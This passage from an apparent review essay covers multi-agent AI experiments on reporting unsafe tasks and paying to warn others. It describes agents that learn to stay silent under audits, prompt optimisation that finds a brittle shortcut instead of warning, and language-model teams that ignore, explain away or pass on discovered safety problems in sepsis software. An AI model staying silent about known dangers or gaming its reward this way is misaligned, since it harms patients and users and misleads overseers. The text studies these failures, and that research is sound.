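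If all four witnesses are silent and one starts to report, the team loses the benefit of 1 and saves only 0.375 in fines. If all four report, it loses the same 1 but saves 1.5. The first report causes the whole loss, and each further report saves another 0.375 without losing anything more. When the agents are nearly always silent, a small decrease in $p$ mostly produces single reports, so during training, reporting lowers the reward.

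Reporting becomes optimal once $D$ exceeds $B$, but policies close to silence still converge to it unless $D$ exceeds $kB$. In the example, a fine just over 1 makes reporting optimal, but the fine must exceed 4 to remove this trap, or 8 if there are eight witnesses. Additional witnesses give the team more chances to stop an unsafe task if they report, but they also raise the fine needed to remove the trap.

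A witness has a reason to stay silent only if the other witnesses are silent too. If another witness reports, the task stops anyway, and a witness that stays silent only risks a fine. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which a witness stays silent because it can leave the reporting to others.

Whenever $D$ exceeds $B$, the threshold $p_*$ is above one half. So under these exact updates, agents that start out silent half of the time would learn to report if the audits were in place from the beginning. Teams that learned silence before the audits began, the case Casheekar and Tangirala study, may stay silent.

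### Which audits bring a silent team to report

The main theorem gives a condition for audits to succeed. A group is the set of agents that share one policy. The designer looks for a group whose total expected fines exceed the most it could earn by staying silent, whatever the other groups do. In this sum, each task counts once for every witness in the group. Such a group will learn to report, which stops all the tasks its members witness. The designer then removes those tasks and looks for another group whose fines exceed what it could earn by staying silent about the remaining ones.

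If the designer can work through all the groups this way, exact gradient updates lead every group to report, as long as no group starts out certain to report or certain to stay silent. If the procedure gets stuck, a team that starts close enough to silence never reaches the point where every group reports, except possibly when there are exact ties.

Separate policies help because a task then counts only once in each group. In the example, the task counts four times when all four witnesses share a policy, so the fines must exceed 4, but total fines of 1.5 can be enough when each witness has its own policy. The designer could set the expected fine at 1.2 for one witness and 0.1 for each of the others. The first witness loses more by silence than the task is worth, so it learns to report. Once it does, the others gain nothing from silence, so even a small fine gives them a reason to report.

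Separating the policies works only if audits are concentrated in this way. If each of the four policies faces an expected fine of 0.375, none meets the condition, and a nearly silent team stays silent. For a symmetric family of games, Casheekar and Tangirala prove that the cheapest audits that meet the condition with a fixed safety margin cost exactly $k$ times as much for one shared policy as for separate policies.

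The trap also depends on the witnesses choosing independently at random. Suppose instead that a single random draw decides whether they all stay silent or all report. The task then goes ahead with probability $p$ instead of $p^k$, and the expected reward is $(B - D)p$, or $-0.5p$ in the example. This rises steadily as $p$ falls, so training moves towards reporting from any starting point.

Sharing a network had the opposite effect in the prisoners' riddle, where Foerster and colleagues found that it helped agents learn. Unlike the witnesses in the reporting game, those agents needed a common code, which is easier to find if they all learn the same one.

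### What the networks learned

Casheekar and Tangirala tested these predictions on 24 witness graphs, which show the agents that witness each task. Each graph had 64 agents and 128 tasks, with four or eight witnesses per task. The agents trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy changes at each update.

Four of the eight situations the agents met were legitimate, with tasks they should complete and no fines, so that agents could not succeed by reporting everything. Agents could see which situation they were in, but had to learn from the reward which ones called for reports. The agents first trained without audits until each reported only about once in 100,000 decisions. The researchers then introduced the audits and continued training.

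The main comparison was between two ways of dividing agents among networks. "Witness groups" kept any two witnesses of the same task in different networks. "Shuffled groups" had the same sizes and each agent had the same chance of an audit, but the researchers assigned agents to them at random. A run succeeded if the team completed less than 1% of unsafe tasks and at least 90% of legitimate ones. Each arrangement had two runs per graph:

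| Arrangement | Unsafe tasks completed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Witness groups | 51.20% | 9 of 48 |
| Shuffled groups | 84.79% | 0 of 48 |
| Witness groups, same audit probability for all agents | 99.95% | 0 of 48 |
| A separate network for every agent | 71.33% | 0 of 48 |
| One shared network, independent draws | 99.99% | 0 of 48 |
| One shared network, common draw | Below 0.01% | 48 of 48 |

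Separating the witnesses lowered unsafe completions by 33.59 percentage points (95% interval 21 to 45), but the teams still completed about half of the unsafe tasks. Eight of the nine successes came from graphs in which a task's witnesses were neighbours on a ring.

Part of the advantage came from designing the audits for witness groups. When the researchers designed audits for the shuffled groups too, at the same budget, the difference fell to 26 points. Separating witnesses matters most when audits are scarce. With double the budget for both groups, the difference fell to about 5 points, and the interval included zero. At eight times the original budget, even the single shared network with independent draws succeeded in 35 of 48 runs.

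Audit placement mattered even when the groups and the budget stayed the same. On 24 further graphs, teams completed 57% of unsafe tasks when the researchers used the theorem's condition to place the audits, and almost 100% when the placement method considered only whether any set of agents could profit by staying silent together. That second method ensures that reporting is optimal but ignores how the agents learn.

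Meeting the condition did not guarantee success. Among the arrangements it applies to, the condition held in 78 runs at the original budget, and only 10 of those succeeded. None of the 162 runs where it did not hold succeeded. The theorem assumes exact gradients, but PPO estimates them from samples. At the start of the audited phase, a typical batch of 512 episodes had about an 82% chance of containing no reports in unsafe situations, and such a batch provides no evidence about the reward for reporting in them. Lack of exploration therefore slowed these teams even when the expected reward favoured reporting. On a subset of graphs, training witness groups four times as long raised successes from 8 to 14 out of 24.

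One experiment tested the trap by resetting trained networks so that every agent was silent 95% of the time. Reports were then frequent enough to learn from, but $p$ was still above the threshold, at most 0.85 in these games. The single shared network returned to almost complete silence in all 72 runs, as the formula predicts. Witness groups succeeded in 32 of 72 runs, compared with 19 without the reset.

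The common draw's perfect record could have several explanations, which the experiment did not separate. The draw changes the expected reward, restricts exploration to the two outcomes that matter, and makes PPO's updates effectively larger. A common draw would be awkward in practice because the whole team reports or stays silent together. If a situation contained both safe and unsafe tasks, the team would stop all of them or none.

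The games lasted one step, the agents were small networks with 32 hidden units, and the same eight situations recurred throughout training. The agents did not have to recognise an unfamiliar danger or gather evidence about it. The designer also had to know who witnessed what. When the researchers planned the groups and audits using records that listed the wrong witnesses for 10% of tasks, witness groups completed 66% of unsafe tasks instead of 51%.

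### Fining silence or fining the outcome

The audits also assume that the auditor can verify that an agent knowingly stayed silent, even when another witness has already stopped the task. That may be hard outside a simulation, and fining silence in such cases helps create the trap. Casheekar and Tangirala show this effect of the fine for one task with a benefit of 1, two witnesses and no other penalty for silence. If the total expected fine is 1.5 and applies to silence itself, the team's reward is $p^2 - 1.5p$, and training moves towards silence from any $p$ above 0.75.

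If the same fine applies only when the unsafe task goes ahead, the reward becomes $p^2 - 1.5p^2 = -0.5p^2$, which rises steadily as the agents report more. A single report spares both witnesses the fine, so one agent can raise the team's reward by reporting, even if the other stays silent. Casheekar and Tangirala have not shown that this works with several tasks or other penalties for silence, and did not train any networks with this kind of fine.

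## Language models that can pay to warn another agent

The witnesses in the reporting game were small networks that could learn the value of a report only from their rewards, whereas a language model can respond immediately to payoffs stated in its prompt. Malenfant used this ability in the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, the most direct test so far of warnings that require a sacrifice. In this game, an agent must give up some of its own payoff to find out about a danger to another.

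### How the game works

In the basic version, two agents each own a case, which is a list of options with visible values. One option in each case is unsafe, but its owner cannot see which, and only the other agent can find out. In Malenfant's worked example, the cases are:

| Owner | Options and their values | Unsafe option | Best safe option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | A 13, C 8, B 6, D 2 | A | C |
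| Agent 2 | C 11, A 10, D 7, B 5 | C | A |

Each agent first either answers an easy question about its own case or makes a query. Answering the question, such as which option has the lowest value, earns a local reward of 0.35. Querying subtracts 0.10 from the agent's reward and reveals the unsafe option in the *other* agent's case. An agent that has queried can then post an anonymous warning on a shared board, for instance that option C in case 2 is unsafe. Finally, each agent picks an option from its own case. It earns 0.15 for picking the best safe option, and another 0.50 if both agents do so.

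Querying therefore sets an agent back by 0.45, made up of the fee and the local reward it forgoes. If agents pass on what they learn, heed warnings and choose wrongly without one, an agent's payoff is:

| | Other agent queries | Other agent takes the local reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent takes the local reward | 0.50 | 0.35 |

There are two stable outcomes, one where both agents query and one where neither does. Both earn more when both query, but querying is the better choice only if an agent is more than 90% sure the other will too.

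The agent pays for the query that reveals the danger, and can then post the warning for free. The equivalent for a sentinel would be whatever it gives up to keep watch, which the definition of a costly warning leaves out. However, a sentinel may also save itself by keeping watch, whereas the agent learns nothing about its own case from a query. The information is useful only to the other agent, so deciding to query amounts to deciding to warn.

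### The share at which warning pays

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant replaced the other agent with a script that always queries, warns and heeds warnings. The model being tested then earns its 0.15 whatever it does, and the pair earns the team reward only if the model queries. Malenfant also varied how the pair divided that reward. Together the two agents receive 2 × 0.50 = 1, of which the model gets a share $\alpha$. If a query costs $k$, the model's payoffs are

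$$\text{query: } 0.15 + \alpha - k \qquad\qquad \text{local reward: } 0.15 + 0.35$$

so querying pays when

$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

At the usual cost of 0.10, the model needs a share of more than 0.45, which an equal split provides. An equal split is not enough if a query costs more than 0.15, because the model bears the whole cost but gets only half the benefit, like one of Holmström's workers. Querying still benefits the pair at every cost Malenfant tested, because it adds at least 1 to their combined payoff and costs at most 0.75.

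Unlike the reward-sharing weight $s$, the share $\alpha$ divides only the team reward, so even a model with a large share keeps all of its local reward and pays the full cost of its query.

Each model made 3,015 decisions, covering 67 combinations of share and query cost. For each of nine costs, Malenfant estimated the share at which the model would query half of the time and compared it with the formula. The mean error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, queried more than half of the time in every combination, so they had no switching point to estimate. The models queried in the following percentages of decisions:

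| Model | All shares where querying loses | Share 0.05 too low | Exact tie | Share 0.05 above the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

The small errors for Sol and Nemotron come almost entirely from ties, where the two payoffs were equal. Sol usually queried in these cases, which makes its estimated switching point slightly too low, while Nemotron usually took the local reward, which makes its estimate slightly too high. When the payoffs differed, both followed the formula nearly perfectly.

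### Warning at a loss

Fable queried in 97.9% of the decisions where doing so lowered its payoff, and Opus in 46.3%. Both correctly answered every test question about which action had the higher payoff, so they had not miscalculated. Malenfant also asked the models for a one-line reason. In one case where the local reward was worth 0.50 and a query 0.45, Fable wrote, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." Such reasons are consistent with the models' choices but may not be what caused them.

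Opus was more willing to query when it stood to lose more. It queried in only 14.8% of decisions when its share was just too low, compared with 46.3% across all losing shares. Its mean error of 0.030 does not reflect this odd pattern because it describes the switch near the tie.

Fable queried much less often when it played the full game against a copy of itself than it did with the scripted partner. Its query rate was 26.7% at the usual cost and 5.6% at a cost of 0.15. One possible reason is that taking the local reward was certain to lead to an unsafe choice with the scripted partner, while a query in the full game may achieve nothing. Fable also often broke the required format, and its pairs never earned the team reward.

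The full game becomes a social dilemma when a query costs between 0.15 and 0.30. In that range, both agents score higher if both query than if neither does, but each scores higher still if only the other queries. At a cost of 0.20, Sol queried 77.8% of the time and Opus 53.3%. At 0.40, where even joint querying no longer benefits the agents, the rates fell to 4.4% and 13.3%. In the dilemma, both models queried more than self-interest would predict, which is consistent with trying to maximise the pair's score.

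### Larger groups and named warnings

In larger groups the agents form a ring, in which each can query only the next agent's case. Every agent still receives 0.50 if all of them choose correctly, so the benefit does not shrink with group size as it does when a group averages its payoffs. But each agent has to rely more on the others, because a single missing warning can lose everyone the team reward. With two agents, querying is worthwhile if the other is at least 90% likely to query, whereas with ten, each of the other nine must be about 99% likely to query.

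Opus's query rate fell from 90.0% to 14.7% as the group grew from two agents to ten. This is a sensible response to the greater risk, since an agent gains nothing by querying if the others rarely do. Sol still queried 96% of the time in groups of ten, but its groups earned the team reward in only 68.9% of games, because ten agents that are each right 96% of the time are all right only about two thirds of the time. Nemotron's query rate showed no clear trend. Muse's fell from 47.8% to 17.6%, but Muse also broke the format more often. These models faced the same stated payoffs, so group size alone does not determine whether agents fall silent.

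Malenfant also tested whether attaching the author's name to each warning made a difference, using thirteen models with downloadable weights. On average, names changed the query rate by only 0.2 percentage points and lowered team success by 2.6 points. Success fell by 22.2 points for one model and 15.6 for another, and rose by 4.4 for a third. None of these effects remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The other ten models never succeeded, with or without names.

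This was a weak test of anonymity. With only two agents, a warning about one agent's case must have come from the other, so leaving off the name concealed little. Each game was also separate, so a named author could not build a reputation.

### Stated payoffs and trained rewards

In all the experiments described so far in this section, the payoffs were only text in a prompt. The models' weights did not change, so a model that queried at a loss was no less likely to do so next time. The results show how extensively trained models respond to a description of incentives, but not what those incentives would teach a model over many rounds.

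A language model's response to a payoff can differ in either direction from what training on that payoff would produce. Fable's tendency to query at a loss presumably comes from its earlier training, not from the share it was offered. If Fable trained for long enough on its private payoff, each losing query would lower its reward and the tendency might disappear. Sol switched at the right share, but an untrained network might not find the same rule. Sol could read what a query does and could rely on its partner to understand a warning, whereas the untrained sentinel and forager have to discover both.

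Malenfant trained the weights of some models, but not on the game's payoffs. Supervised fine-tuning taught thirteen models to imitate scripted examples of agents querying, warning and heeding warnings. Eleven models were trained with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE. In that training, 85% of the reward was for matching a target action and the rest was for following the format, regardless of what a query cost the model or saved the other agent.

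Imitation sometimes worked well. It raised the team success of SmolLM3-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, from 0.9% to 64.7%, while RLOO alone barely changed it. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B learned to query 74.5% of the time, up from 0.4%, but reached only 0.7% team success because its queries rarely led the other agent to choose correctly.

### A shortcut that made warnings unnecessary

Another method Malenfant tried, GEPA, did use the game's payoffs, but it changed the prompt and not the weights. In GEPA, a model reads records of its own games with their scores and proposes better instructions, and those that score well are kept. The score was the average of the agents' payoffs, including the cost of queries, so this amounts to learning under shared reward.

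For Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the basic version of the game, the highest-valued option was always unsafe. Nobody told the models this, but in three separate runs GEPA produced the same instructions for Muse, to assume that the highest-valued option is unsafe and pick the next one. Agents that follow this rule need no warnings and can all take the local reward. Each earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, compared with 0.55 if they query and warn.

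To find out what the optimised prompts relied on, Malenfant kept them fixed and changed which options were unsafe. In one version of this remapping test, danger had nothing to do with value. In the other, the lowest-valued option was always the unsafe one. Muse's team success was:

| Muse's instructions | Highest value unsafe | Unrelated to value | Lowest value unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2% | 89.1% | 100% |
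| Optimised for score | 100% | 12.5% | 0% |

Agents with the original instructions did well in both new versions, so the games were not too hard. Agents with the optimised instructions still did not query, and they kept applying a rule that no longer worked. When the lowest-valued option was unsafe, they never made an unsafe choice, but they always rejected the best option because they thought it was dangerous. Similarly, a forager that has learned that hawks come only at dusk would do well without a sentinel until the hawks changed their habits.

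The Opus results show that success rates in the original game are not enough to judge a set of instructions. GEPA produced three sets for Opus, and all three led to 100% team success in that game. Agents given one set queried every time and still reached 100% in both new versions. Agents given the other two hardly ever queried, and their success fell to 12.5% and then 0%, as Muse's did.

Sharing reward therefore does not guarantee warnings, even when the agents learn successfully. If the listener can predict the danger from what it already sees, the team earns more reward when the other agent stays silent. The evolved robots with a compass may have stopped signalling for a similar reason.

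### Giving credit for useful information

Malenfant's remedy is CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer). It also searches for better instructions, but it makes the shortcut fail during training. CREDIT creates four versions of every game with identical visible text, varying which of each agent's two highest-valued options is unsafe. No rule based on the visible values can be right in all four, so an agent can be sure of choosing correctly only if it receives a warning.

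CREDIT then replays each version $h$ with the agent querying and with the agent taking the local reward, and compares the average payoffs:

$$V(h) = R_{\text{query}}(h) - R_{\text{local}}(h)$$

where $R_{\text{local}}$ is the best result the agent could have obtained without querying. An agent that queries in all four versions gets credit equal to the smallest of the four differences, or zero if that is negative.

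If both agents query, warn and choose correctly, their average payoff is 0.55. If one takes the local reward instead of querying, the other has to guess. The average is then 0.20 if it guesses wrongly and 0.775 if it guesses correctly, so the query is worth 0.35 in the first case and −0.225 in the second. If both cases occur among the four versions, the credit is zero.

This standard is very strict because a lucky guess in one version removes the credit for all four. Opus's credit was zero in the final checks of all three sets of instructions, so other parts of the method must have kept its agents querying. CREDIT trains querying, warning and heeding warnings separately before combining them. The querying stage compares the worst outcome of each choice, which in this example favours querying by 0.55 to 0.20.

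With CREDIT's instructions, Muse and Opus queried every time, and their teams succeeded in every game across all three versions. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B queried 99% of the time but succeeded in only 42% of the original games because its agents still often failed to pass on a warning or act on it.

CREDIT taught the models to warn reliably, but not to stop when warnings were useless. When the lowest-valued option is the unsafe one, agents can safely pick the highest-valued option and need no warning. Muse and Opus still paid for queries in that case and earned 0.55 each, when they could have earned 1.00. In Malenfant's replays, Opus's queries improved the result 100% of the time in the original game, 25% of the time when danger was unrelated to value, and never when the lowest-valued option was unsafe.

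Neither GEPA nor CREDIT varied how much reward the agents shared. Malenfant varied the share only in prompts, and so did not test how it affects what agents learn.

### Bargaining in a language both sides know

In Cao and colleagues' fruit-bargaining experiment, selfish agents that had to invent their own symbols got no benefit from cheap talk. Language models do much better in a similar situation. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of models bought wood, stone and gold from a common supply. Each model had private projects that needed particular combinations of materials, and was prompted to maximise its own total reward. If the pair's combined requests for any material exceeded the supply, both got nothing for that round.

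The researchers measured the pair's combined reward as a percentage of the best possible. Being able to exchange free messages before buying made a large difference:

| Conflict between the agents' projects | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| Moderate | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| None | 56.8% | 87.2% |

A shared language is one likely reason for the contrast with Cao's agents. When a language model writes that it will take six stone, its partner interprets the message correctly the first time, so the pair does not start out in a babbling equilibrium. Cao's agents could get stuck in one because they had to learn from reward what each symbol meant.

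But in Yao's game, each agent has a strong selfish reason to reveal what it plans to buy, because a clash leaves it with nothing. A sentinel that gains nothing from the forager's survival has no such reason to communicate. A common language saves agents from having to invent an alarm call, but it doesn't change their incentive to give one. The messages in Yao's game also concerned materials rather than threats, and agents could send them without penalty.

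An agent may understand a message and still not act on it. Using a language model as a judge, Yao and colleagues found that agents had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of the rounds where they asked for too much. In a further test with one pairing, the researchers showed both agents each other's projects from the start. The pair overdrew the supply in 8.1% of rounds, down from 12.3%, but broke agreements almost as often.

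### Silence in teams with a common goal

Language models working in a team can also miss or ignore dangers when their interests do not conflict. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for software that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no software could do both. The researchers measured safety by the percentage of cases caught.

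Teams built less safe software than single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 for two other Claude models. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or pass it on. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing the software and in discovering and fixing the problem accounted for 84% of the gap.

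That analysis is correlational, but the researchers also changed how the teams worked. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety helped on most models, and the most reliable remedy combined this with a written safety specification. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible did not reliably help, as one would expect if responsibility had been diffuse.

Another version required programmers to report any safety concern to the manager. This is almost an instruction to warn, but it did not eliminate the gap either. An agent may stay silent because it never ran the finished software and so has no concern to report.

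Programmers in the standard teams also stayed silent originally in part because they could not send messages. Adding a group chat helped somewhat with two of the models but was unreliable overall. The gap was smaller in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less well there.

The researchers did not train the models during the experiment, and the instructions set no penalty for raising a problem, so neither a conflict of interest nor a penalty for warning can explain the gap. Rewards from earlier training may still have contributed. The researchers point out that developers train models to follow instructions closely, so a model told to program one part of a system may leave the rest alone.

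### Warnings that arrive too late

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each act for a different person. Across 77 scenarios, it compared these teams with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one set of scenarios, researchers' agents shared a limited budget for running AI models. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate. Agents were also less likely to act in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

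The users wanted different things, so these results reflect both conflicting incentives and poor coordination. Two other sets of scenarios help to separate these causes. In one, agents had to find urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the facts showing that a patient's case was urgent sometimes arrived over several calls. Among such patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, some agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. In 57%, the agent handling the booking had them but still did not act on them.

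Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded 81.0% of the time when agents relied on shared patient notes and could not message one another, compared with 69.5% when they could. The most effective remedy was instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

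In the remaining set, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings in which one user had a particular request, sometimes for safety reasons, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. In 94% to 99% of completed cases, the request was sent to the agent that placed the final order, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. An experimenter who looked only at the orders might conclude that the request had never been sent.

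Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that prevented an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured the request in 73.1% of the reruns, compared with 45.5% without the check. The check did not change any agent's goal, so the improvement came from reading messages in time rather than from better incentives.
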